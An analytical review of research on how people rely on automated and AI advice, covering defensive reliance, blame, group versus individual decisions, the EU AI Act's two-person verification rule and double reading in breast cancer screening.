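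When participants were not given an accuracy rate for the algorithm, those who had to report to a lender moved significantly further toward its estimate. If the first estimate was $400,000 and the algorithm's was $376,000, a weight of 0.72 on the algorithm's estimate would give a final figure of about $382,700, compared with $387,300 for a weight of 0.53.

Something about the algorithm seems to have made its advice more attractive to people who expected a review. If borrowers had only wanted to look honest by lowering their estimates, they would probably also have given the human agent more weight when reporting to a lender, because the agent suggested the same reduction. But participants without an accuracy rate gave the agent a weight of 0.58 when reporting to a lender and, judging from the published averages, about 0.57 when deciding whether to sell.

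Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that algorithms look objective. In a follow-up, 101 people chose an adviser for the loan application. The human was the choice of 63% of those whose goal was an accurate estimate, but 54% of those whose goal was an objective estimate chose the algorithm. Participants also rated humans as more prone to bias and algorithms as more prone to error. This fits defensive reliance well, since people appear to have valued the algorithm for how its advice would look. The evidence is weak, though, because the strength of preference for one adviser over the other did not differ significantly between the two groups in a two-sided test (*p* ≈ .08).

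The main result also has limits. The researchers made no specific prediction about it, and the two situations differed only slightly in how much pressure participants felt to justify themselves (3.82 out of 7 for the loan and 3.44 for the sale). The advice was neither right nor wrong, so the experiment shows greater reliance but not over-reliance. The gap was much smaller when participants knew the accuracy rate, but this change could easily be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that publishing an aid's accuracy prevents defensive reliance.

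### Who gets the blame?

Defensive reliance makes sense only if observers really do go easier on people who follow a wrong aid. Research on blame gives mixed answers.

In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) asked 48 people to read about a human analyst and an AI system that produced flawed work together. Participants who believed more strongly that automation is perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI system more. A manager with such beliefs would create the penalties in the factory example. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants also assigned part of the responsibility to an AI assistant, even though most of them described it as a tool.

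Observers seem to expect a person to make up for a machine's failures. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people rated how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were for an accident, and they blamed drivers even when the drivers could not reasonably have avoided it. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants considered the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Assigning someone to oversee a system may therefore increase the blame they receive when it fails.

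Douer and Meyer compared the operator's and the observer's points of view. In each of 30 pairs, one student inspected items with a more accurate and a less accurate alert system while the other watched. The inspectors reported relying much more on the accurate system (6.2 on a seven-point scale), but the observers thought they had relied on it only slightly more (5.0). Douer and Meyer conclude that managers may blame operators for bad results even when the operators were right to trust the system. Operators who expect this would see little protection from blame in following the aid.

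These comparisons don't settle the matter, because defensive reliance depends on the difference between the blame for following wrong advice and the blame for overriding right advice. The studies mostly asked who was responsible after a failure, and they did not ask the same observers to judge both cases. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a military example in which people held a human drone pilot far more responsible for canceling a strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The pilot was not responding to an automated aid, so this only shows that observers may judge the two options very differently.

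### Rejecting good advice

If people are blamed more for following a wrong aid than for overriding a correct one, they may protect themselves by relying on the aid too little. Suppose the factory inspector takes the full 3-point penalty for passing a defective item, but the manager discovers only one in ten wrongly discarded items. The expected penalty for discarding an intact item falls to 0.2, and the limit for following the aid falls to 0.2/3.2, or about 6%. Since 9% of the items passed by the accurate system are defective, an inspector with no other information would discard every item the system passes.

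Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) found something similar when they gave participants a prediction rule that could not always be right. According to Patil and colleagues, people who were accountable for accuracy used the rule less and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity, but it helps only if people can find a better method. If a rule for choosing between two options is right 70% of the time, overriding it in a random 30% of cases lowers accuracy to 58%. Accountability in this experiment was a cash bonus, so the results do not show that an interview would have the same effect.

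People may also override good advice because they look at more information than they can use. Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountability made people more easily distracted by cues that had little to do with the answer. An operator who expects to be questioned may collect several weak reasons to doubt a correct recommendation and treat them together as one strong reason.

However, people can rely too little on an aid even without accountability. Douer and Meyer measured how much of the inspectors' behavior was independent of the aid, on a scale from 0% (the inspector always does what the aid indicates) to 100% (the aid has no influence). With the accurate system, the best possible strategy would have scored 12%, but the inspectors scored 49%. Based on the published error rates, the inspectors classified about 81% of items correctly, but would have reached 87% by copying the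 aid every time. Inspectors in an earlier study without observers had behaved almost identically, so the observers did not cause this. Pressure to catch the aid's mistakes could make such people intervene even more.

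## Do groups that discuss AI advice rely on it more than individuals?

Groups sometimes rely on AI advice more than individuals do, and sometimes less. In an experiment where 326 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, groups followed the AI's predictions more often than individuals did, whether the predictions were right or wrong. In a much smaller experiment with logic puzzles, wrong advice misled groups less often than individuals. Groups may do better when a member who spots the AI's mistake can prove it to the others, or when everyone commits to an answer before seeing the advice. Both explanations are tentative, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

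Members of these groups see the same case and the same advice, and they talk until they settle on one answer, so one member's doubt can stop the group from following wrong advice. This was harder in the cockpit crews, where the pilot could follow the aid before the co-pilot spoke. Like many studies of AI advice, these experiments cover only commission errors.

Whether a group rejects wrong AI advice more often than an individual depends on whether its members can persuade each other. Suppose each of three members independently has a 30% chance of noticing that the advice is wrong, the same as a person working alone. At least one of them will notice 66% of the time, so if that person always convinces the others, the group rejects wrong advice more than twice as often as one person would. But if nobody changes anyone's mind and the majority decides, at least two members must notice, which happens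 only 22% of the time, so the group does somewhat worse than one person.

### Two opposing predictions

Research on advice from other people suggests that groups will discount AI advice. In Minson and Mueller's *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), people who made a judgment with a partner gave other people's estimates less weight than individuals did, and their greater confidence in their own estimates accounted for the difference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, 252 people worked alone or in pairs to estimate nine quantities related to US geography, demographics and commerce, then saw other people's estimates and could revise their own. The pairs' first estimates were slightly more accurate than the individuals', but this lead disappeared after the revisions.

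Pairs have a good reason to change their estimates less than individuals do, as Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013) argued in *Groups weight outside information less than individuals do because they should*. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best final estimate is the average of all the estimates. An individual should then give one outside estimate a weight of a half, but a pair that has already averaged two estimates should give it only a third. Still, the pairs in the experiment appear to have changed their estimates too little, since they would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the outside advice more weight.

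Groups may instead rely on AI advice more than individuals do, because they can use it to settle disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether a defendant will reoffend can't average their answers, as they could with estimates of a city's population, but if they adopt the AI's answer, neither has to give in to the other. Timing may also matter, because Minson and Mueller's pairs had agreed on an estimate, and could feel confident in it, before they saw any advice. A group that sees the AI's answer first has no joint opinion to defend.

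### Predicting who will reoffend

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. US workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk read eight facts about a real defendant, such as age, race, criminal history and current charge. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to assess the risk of reoffending. They then predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years.

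Everyone first worked alone on eight practice cases and learned the true outcome after each one. COMPAS was right on five of the eight. Participants then judged six more cases without feedback, with a bonus of $0.40 for each correct prediction. Of the 326 participants, 93 continued alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. Each group started with three people, but 43 groups were left with two because some members dropped out or were inactive. Group members discussed each case in a text chat and could not move on until they all chose the same prediction.

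The 93 individuals in the control condition saw the same kinds of cases and the AI's predictions but had nobody to discuss them with. Everyone in the main experiment saw the AI's predictions, so it can compare how groups and individuals use advice but can't measure how the advice changes a group's decisions. In a separate pilot study, people without the AI were right 47.5% of the time and agreed with COMPAS on 42.3% of cases.

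| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct predictions. The groups were no better than the individuals at telling good advice from bad. Individuals followed right advice 63% of the time and wrong advice 53% of the time, a gap of 10 percentage points. For groups, the figures were 76% and 68%, a gap of 8 points. Discussion seems to have made people more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

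Whether that shift is harmful depends on how accurate the AI is. Groups gained 13 points on cases where COMPAS was right and lost 15 where it was wrong. COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so the gains and losses nearly canceled. If an AI were right 90% of the time and groups shifted toward it by the same amounts, they would make about 10 points more correct decisions than individuals. The real gain would probably be smaller, because individuals would also follow such an accurate AI most of the time.

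The 68% figure also overstates how often the AI changed a group's mind. There were only two possible answers, so a group that would have made the same wrong prediction without advice still counts as over-relying. This affects individuals and groups alike, so the comparison remains useful.

### Why did the groups follow the AI more?

In the chat logs, some groups began by discussing the AI's prediction, and members who agreed with it cited it to support their own view. Other groups used it to break a tie. "Let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote after the group failed to agree.

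A simple calculation shows that tie-breaking could produce a difference of about the observed size. Suppose each group member initially sides with the AI as often as the individuals did, independently of the other members. Suppose also that three-person groups follow their majority, and that two-person groups go with the AI when they disagree.

| Share who follow the AI | When it is right | When it is wrong |
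|---|---|---|
| Individuals (measured) | 63% | 53% |
| Three-person groups (calculated) | 69% | 54% |
| Two-person groups (calculated) | 86% | 78% |
| All groups, in the experiment's mix of sizes (calculated) | 77% | 65% |
| All groups (measured) | 76% | 68% |

The match is close, but other explanations could fit just as well. If this one is correct, two-person groups should have followed the AI much more than three-person groups, and most of the extra reliance should have come from groups that had lost a member. Comparing the two group sizes would test this.

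One exploratory result suggests that tie-breaking is not the whole explanation. Chiang and colleagues used predictions that participants had made without the AI a few days earlier to measure how each of them weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. In 13 of the 92 groups, even the two most similar members differed sharply. These diverse groups should have had more ties to break, yet they followed the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the others. They were probably also more likely to have only two members, since then only one pair had to differ. But 13 groups are too few to settle this, and the diverse groups did not make more accurate predictions.

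The display may also have contributed to the difference. Each group's chat opened with an automatic message that repeated the AI's prediction, and some members then posted it again. Individuals had no chat and saw the prediction only once. An experiment that repeated the prediction to individuals, or removed it from the chat, could show how much of the difference came from discussion itself.

Group members may also have relied on the AI to avoid blame. Anyone who persuades the others to override it risks costing them their bonus, whereas no particular member is to blame if the group follows the AI's advice and the advice is wrong. The chat logs do not show how often people thought this way.

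### Confidence, fairness and credit

Participants rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Individuals were much less confident when they went against the AI, but group members were not. The difference in confidence between groups and individuals was significant only when they rejected wrong advice, where group members averaged 4.09 and individuals 3.81. But groups rejected wrong advice less often, so the advice they did reject may have been more obviously wrong. Chiang and colleagues similarly suggest that groups override the AI when one member has a strong opinion and follow it when everyone is unsure.

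This result fits only part of Minson and Mueller's account. Discussion may make people more confident when they disagree with advice, but these groups did not become less willing to take it.

Groups' predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants (56.9% and 58.7%). Individuals were right about Black defendants 48.4% of the time, 14 points less often than about white defendants. The groups' smaller gap is surprising because they followed COMPAS more, and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. But the evidence that groups are fairer is weak. Accuracy was only one of three main measures of fairness, and the other two showed no difference between groups and individuals. The *p*-value for accuracy was .028, which would rise to .084 after a standard correction for testing three measures.

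At the end, participants learned the true outcomes and used a pie chart to divide the credit or responsibility for each decision. For correct decisions, individuals gave themselves about 55% of the credit and the AI about 45%. Group members gave roughly a third each to themselves, their teammates and the AI, so the AI's share was smaller in groups. Chiang and colleagues report that groups gave the AI more credit, but they compare its share with an equal split, which was a half for individuals and a third for group members.

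For wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how much responsibility they assigned to the AI or to themselves, again relative to an equal share. So there is no sign that discussion led people to shift blame onto the AI. But an equal share is a third smaller when there are teammates, so each person in a group accepted less of the blame. That could matter if people check advice more carefully when they expect to be held responsible for the result.

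### Discussing the problem before seeing the advice

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared individuals with groups that saw the AI's answer either before or after their discussion. Forty-six master's students solved 19 logic puzzles, such as finding the odd pair of numbers in a list. The "AI" was a scripted imitation of a chatbot that gave 13 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, each with an explanation. The first nine answers were all correct, to build participants' trust.

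Everyone first had one minute to answer each puzzle alone. Individuals then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to make a final choice. Some four-person groups also saw the AI's answer at this point and had two minutes to discuss it. The other groups discussed the puzzle for one minute without the AI and gave a joint answer, then saw the AI's answer and had one more minute to reconsider.

| Correct answers | Groups that saw the AI first | Groups that talked first |
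|---|---|---|
| Members' private answers, combined | 58% | 50% |
| Joint answer before seeing the AI | does not apply | 58% |
| Final answer | 79% | 75% |

The individuals' final answers were right 69% of the time, about the same as the AI's 68%. Natali and colleagues counted someone as misled if they changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Groups were misled significantly less often than individuals. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they made the opposite error, which was to keep a wrong answer, or change to another wrong one, after right advice.

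These results conflict with those of the reoffending experiment, where groups accepted more wrong advice. The difference could be due to the tasks. A student who finds the rule behind a number puzzle can show it to the others, who can then check it, whereas nobody can prove from eight facts that a defendant will not reoffend. A member who notices a mistake can therefore convince the rest of the group more easily when the task is a puzzle.

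Groups may also have done better because they combined more people's answers. If four people were each right 69% of the time, made independent errors and voted without talking, their vote would be right about 77% of the time (with ties broken at random), which is between the two group scores. But all four would see the same wrong advice, so their errors would not be independent and the vote would probably do somewhat worse. Comparing the real groups with artificial ones, made up of people who worked alone, would separate the two effects.

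The groups that talked first were misled less than those that saw the AI's answer first, but they also rejected more good advice. This fits Minson and Mueller's prediction, since a group that already has a joint answer may be reluctant to give it up. But the groups that talked first may have rejected good advice because they ran out of time, since they had only one minute to consider the AI's answer and the others had two.

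The experiment was also very small. The paper reports six groups, but its statistics imply seven, of which three saw the AI first and four talked first. The 4-point difference in their final scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +18 points if every puzzle counts as an independent observation, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same few groups solved all the puzzles. The results don't show which order is better, but they are a reason to test the order in a larger experiment.

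In the study by Natali and colleagues, the AI's advice seems to have helped the groups that talked first about twice as much as their initial discussion did. Combining the members' private answers would have produced 38 errors across these groups. Discussion reduced the total to 32, and a further minute with the AI's advice reduced it to 19, although the extra minute of talking may have contributed. These figures seem to conflict with the study's conclusion that discussion with peers is the most powerful way to improve performance.

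### Expert teams that answer first

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI advice rarely misleads teams of experts who answer before seeing it. The study used two trivia tournaments, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. On the questions that tested reliance, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. The systems, which used language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were 30% to 80% accurate.

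The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. When it was wrong and at least one AI system was right, they failed to correct it in 3.9% of cases.

These percentages are much lower than the 68% over-reliance in the reoffending experiment, but they measure something different. The 1.7% includes many questions where the AI systems supported the team's right answer, so the team had no reason to change it. In the 62 cases where neither system supported the right answer, teams abandoned it 12.9% of the time. The reoffending experiment counted every case of wrong advice, including those where the group would have been wrong anyway.

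Teams most often missed the AI's help when one system gave the right answer and the other backed the team's wrong one. This happened in 31 of the 998 chances for the AI to help, and teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of those 31 cases, about half of all the missed chances. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. But the team and the system that agreed with it outnumbered the other system two to one, and siding with the majority was usually wise. When at least one system backed a team's right answer, the team abandoned it only 0.5% of the time.

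No individuals worked with the same AI systems in the tournaments, so the results cannot show whether teams rely on AI more or less than individuals do. A single expert who answered first might also have been misled only rarely. The players were unusually well prepared to judge the advice. They knew the game, cared about winning, and chose their AI teammates before each round, after watching them play. As the tournaments went on, they became better at picking the right answer when the two systems disagreed.

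On other questions, the AI systems could answer by themselves unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have without it. But 73% of the decisions to mute came after the best moment, when wrong answers might already have lost the team points. Even experts who are good at judging an AI's answers can be slow to stop it from acting alone.

### Other ways to involve more people, or more AI

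Organizations can also add a critic to the discussion, show people a peer's opinion, or combine independent judgments without discussion. The table shows how each option affected reliance, compared with a group that had no critic or an individual who saw only the AI's advice.

| Arrangement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic that challenges the advice throughout the discussion | No significant change | No significant change |
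| AI critic that only asks opening questions about the advice | No significant change | Possibly lower |
| Peer's opinion always shown | Lower | Higher |
| Peer's opinion on request | Lower | Higher overall, but not among some of those who asked |
| Independent judgments, with a second person to break ties | Higher | Lower |

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, used GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, as a devil's advocate, which argues against a position to test it. Their 120 groups of two or three people also predicted whether defendants would reoffend, but this time each member made a private prediction before seeing the AI's, and the majority decided. The devil's advocate challenged the AI's prediction in some groups and the majority's opinion in others. It either asked a few questions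 at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Groups made significantly more accurate decisions when the devil's advocate challenged the AI's prediction throughout the discussion (*p* = .047). None of the four versions significantly reduced over-reliance. When the devil's advocate only asked opening questions about the AI's prediction, groups followed correct predictions slightly more often, but this could easily be due to chance (*p* = .062). The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance too, because comparing four versions with the same control group raises the chance of at least one false positive on a given measure to as much as about 19%.

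The devil's advocate also did not reliably help where groups needed it most. The researchers had deliberately trained the predicting AI on data that left out Black defendants with few prior crimes, and it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants in the experiment. The devil's advocate had no information about this gap. A critic with information about gaps in an AI's training data could ask more useful questions, and a newer language model might argue better.

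People may also dislike having such a critic. Members of groups with the most accurate version gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their teammates' information. A manager who judged the tool by staff satisfaction might therefore remove the version that worked best.

Seeing a second opinion can make an individual rely less on AI advice, even without discussion. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether each of 20 movie reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw the answer of a peer who had done the task earlier without the AI. Those who always saw a peer's answer followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly in the first experiment (428 participants), and it fell in two of the four versions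 of the second (516 participants).

The second opinions may have been too poor to help. The researchers chose peers by how often they agreed with the AI, and one set agreed with it on only about 30% of the reviews, or 6 out of 20. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 20, so a peer who agreed with it on 6 could be right on at most 11, which are those 6 and the AI's 5 errors. These peers were at best only slightly better than chance, yet their disagreement still led participants to reject good advice. Telling participants that the second opinion came from a person rather than another AI made no significant difference. Second opinions seem to reduce reliance by showing people that someone or something disagrees, and people are not good at telling when the disagreement is mistaken.

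In a third experiment, 336 people worked on the same task, and some could request the peer's answer. Across all participants, this option again reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance only among people who had used the option, and only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues compared these people with similar participants who had no such option, but the two groups may still have differed in ways the comparison missed, such as how careful they were from the beginning.

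### Combining judgments without discussion

The remaining option is to keep people from seeing the AI's answer at all. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The result is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

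Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. When the AI is right, the final decision is wrong only if both people are wrong, so the decision is right 91% of the time. When the AI is wrong, both people must be right to overrule it, which happens 49% of the time. The procedure therefore keeps most of the AI's right answers but fails to correct about half of its wrong ones. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the final decision would be right about 81% of the time.

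Berger and colleagues tested this on ten existing datasets, containing more than 41,000 human decisions in total, from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

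The cases where a person's first judgment differed from the AI's advice explain this pattern. When the AI was right, people who received its advice adopted it 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person sided against the AI 47% of the time.

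These wrong decisions are not automation bias, because nobody saw the AI's answer. The second person made the same mistake as the AI, probably because some cases are hard for both people and AI. Keeping people independent prevents them from deferring to the AI, but it does not ensure that they notice its errors.

The procedure also required a second person to judge between 22% and 49% of the cases, depending on the task, while the alternative used one person throughout. Some of the improvement may come from this extra judgment. A fairer test would compare the procedure with having two people discuss the AI's advice on the same share of cases.

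How much a second person helps depends heavily on how well that person performs. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers in the five datasets that allowed it. Compared with working with AI advice, low performers gained 17 points when paired with a high performer but did about 1 point worse when paired with another low performer. An organization with few experts could therefore save them for the disagreements.

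All these results come from simulated combinations of people who had worked alone, not from live teams. In a real workplace, a second person who received only the disputed cases would soon realize that a colleague and the AI had disagreed. If that person also knew which answer came from the AI, their judgment would no longer be independent, and they might simply side with the AI. To prevent this, an organization could mix in some undisputed cases and hide both earlier answers.

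## Do workplace rules that require a second person protect against a wrong aid?

Rules that require a second person are based more on expectation than on measured results. In the closest test, pairs of radiologists screening for breast cancer missed more cancers with an AI system's advice than without it, although they also raised fewer false alarms. Research on airliners suggests that monitoring pilots are reluctant to take over the controls, but it does not show how many automation errors they prevent. A European rule that two people must verify biometric identifications does not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet have measured its effect.

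The three safeguards differ in what the second person can see, and in what has to go wrong before an error gets through.

| Setting | Does the second person see the aid's output? | Does the second person see the first one's answer? | An error gets through if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification in the EU | Yes, because the task is to verify it | The law leaves this open | Both people confirm a wrong match |
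| Breast screening | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | Neither reader flags the cancer, or the discussion dismisses it |
| Airliners | Yes, on the shared flight deck | Yes, as the other pilot acts | Neither pilot notices, or nobody acts in time |

### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Remote biometric identification systems recognize people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, forbids organizations from acting on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, allows law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities to skip the second check where it is disproportionate under EU or national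 law. This exception could remove the safeguard where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law and postponed the rule to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then fall under it only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private company could therefore keep using an older, unchanged system without a second check.

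*Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match for the person concerned. It cites no evidence on how many wrong matches a second person would catch. The requirement is also light, since the two people may work for the same organization, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate verifications may be enough. Such a log shows that two people entered a confirmation, which is weak evidence that either of them compared the faces.

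"Separately" suggests that each person makes their own comparison. But neither the article nor the recital requires an organization to hide the first person's answer from the second, as a blinded check would. A second reviewer who sees that both the system and a trained colleague have accepted the match has little reason to expect a mistake.

Even with blinding, the benefit depends on whether the same faces fool both reviewers. If one reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of the system's false matches, two reviewers with independent errors would both confirm only 9%. But a system that compares faces will tend to pick out people who look alike. If a fifth of its false matches are close lookalikes that fool each reviewer 90% of the time, and the others fool each reviewer 15% of the time, one reviewer still confirms 30% but two reviewers both confirm 18%. The second reviewer then prevents 40% of the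 first reviewer's errors instead of 70%. Adding a second reviewer also blocks more correct matches, because either reviewer can reject one. If each independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will reject 19%.

The rule covers only commission errors. It applies when the system identifies somebody, so if the system misses a person it should have found, nobody has anything to verify.

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, but in a different paragraph. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that helps overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness may reduce commission errors somewhat, as it did in the student crew experiment. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, AI governance specialists warn that human oversight is not a complete safeguard, because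 it relies on the overseer to know when a system's decision needs questioning. A second overseer with the same training and trust in the system does little to solve that problem.

### Breast screening before modern AI

European guidelines recommend that two people read each screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, a binding national guideline requires it. Two radiologists there first read the images independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the program recalls the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains. At the sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader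 for double reading*, however, the second reader could see the first one's opinion.

The early evidence of automation bias in mammography comes from readers working alone. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and the output of a program that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many cases where the program failed. The program left nine of the cancers unmarked, and the readers recalled these women 21% of the time, compared with 46% for another 19 readers who saw the same images without the program's output.

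The missing marks may not explain all of this gap. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the unaided test only after seeing the results of the aided one. The readers with the aid also recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had marked correctly (81%, compared with 90% for the unaided readers), so they may have been more reluctant to recall anybody. If that reluctance explains 9 of the 25 percentage points, 16 are left for the missing marks to explain. Some of the cancers were also probably invisible on the images. When these are excluded, readers detected 54% of the unmarked cancers without the aid and 33% with it.

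A second reader would have caught some of these cancers, but fewer if both readers used the aid. The table applies the 54% and 33% rates to pairs of readers, assuming that their errors are independent and that a cancer counts as caught if either reader flags it.

| Readers | Share of the unmarked cancers detected |
|---|---|
| One reader without the aid (measured) | 54% |
| One reader with the aid (measured) | 33% |
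| Two readers, neither with the aid (calculated) | 79% |
| Two readers, one with the aid (calculated) | 69% |
| Two readers, both with the aid (calculated) | 55% |

On these cancers, two readers with the aid would do about as well as one reader without it. Hiding the aid's output from one of the two would recover more than half of what the pair loses. Real pairs would probably do worse than the pairs in the table, since some cancers are hard for everyone to see. The table also leaves out the cancers that an aid helps people find, which could easily outnumber the ones it makes them miss.

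Radiologists also worked alone in the more recent experiment, in which wrong AI ratings misled even very experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the AI system was simulated and gave correct ratings in the first ten cases, then wrong ones in 12 of the remaining 40. The experiment shows how strongly radiologists can defer to a system they think is good, but not how often a real system would mislead them or whether a colleague would notice the errors.

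### AI in place of a reader

Large trials since 2023 have mostly tested whether AI can do some of the second reader's work. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a radiologist and the AI together found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), which showed that the replacement was not worse. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's results when they read the images. The AI therefore could not bias that reading, and the trial's success supports keeping the two judgments independent.

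In MASAI, another Swedish trial, radiologists did see the AI's output. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure in which the AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Yet the procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

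Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, are a better measure of omission errors than the number of cancers found, because that number excludes cancers that everyone missed. If radiologists had stopped looking carefully at examinations with low scores, interval cancers should have become more common. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, they were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was no worse.

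MASAI is good evidence that a screening program can drop the second reader for most women if it adds an accurate AI system. It does not show that the remaining readers resisted automation bias. They may have missed some cancers because the AI gave a low score, while it helped them find a larger number of others. Much the same applies to AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which radiologists reading alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it.

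The German study by Eisemann and colleagues kept two readers for each examination. It covered 461,818 women, and radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software. The software labeled highly unsuspicious examinations "normal". If a radiologist was about to pass an examination the software had rated highly suspicious, it displayed a warning and suggested where to look. One of the two readers used the software for 152,970 women, and both used it for 107,769. The two groups combined had a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 after statistical adjustment, compared with 5.7 for women whose readers did not use the software. Because the main comparison combines the two groups, it does not show whether two readers with AI do better than one with AI and one without.

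The study's figures contain a possible sign of omission errors. The software also labeled the examinations in the comparison group, but the radiologists did not see those labels.

| Examinations that the software labeled "normal" | Radiologists saw the label | Radiologists did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers that the radiologists found anyway | 20 | 25 |
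| Cancers found per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the other group's rate, the radiologists who used the software would have found about 36 of these cancers instead of 20. The "normal" label may have made them look less carefully. But with only 45 cancers in total, the difference is of borderline statistical significance, and radiologists may have chosen to use the software for easier cases.

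Even if those 16 cancers were really lost, the software probably did more good than harm. Radiologists changed their minds after about half of its warnings, and doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women. The other reader might have caught some of the 204 without the warning, but that share would have to be very large to cancel the gain.

### Two readers who see the same AI output

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested more directly whether double reading protects against an AI system's mistakes. Three radiologists examined mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two of them read each examination, the second without knowing the first one's answer. If either flagged it, two of the three discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. They first did this without AI, then repeated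 it after a six-week break with the AI system's scores and marks on the screen, including during the discussions.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that at least one reader flagged (of 379) | 318 | 295 |
| Cancers recalled after the discussion (of 379) | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women correctly not recalled (of 379) | 255 | 326 |

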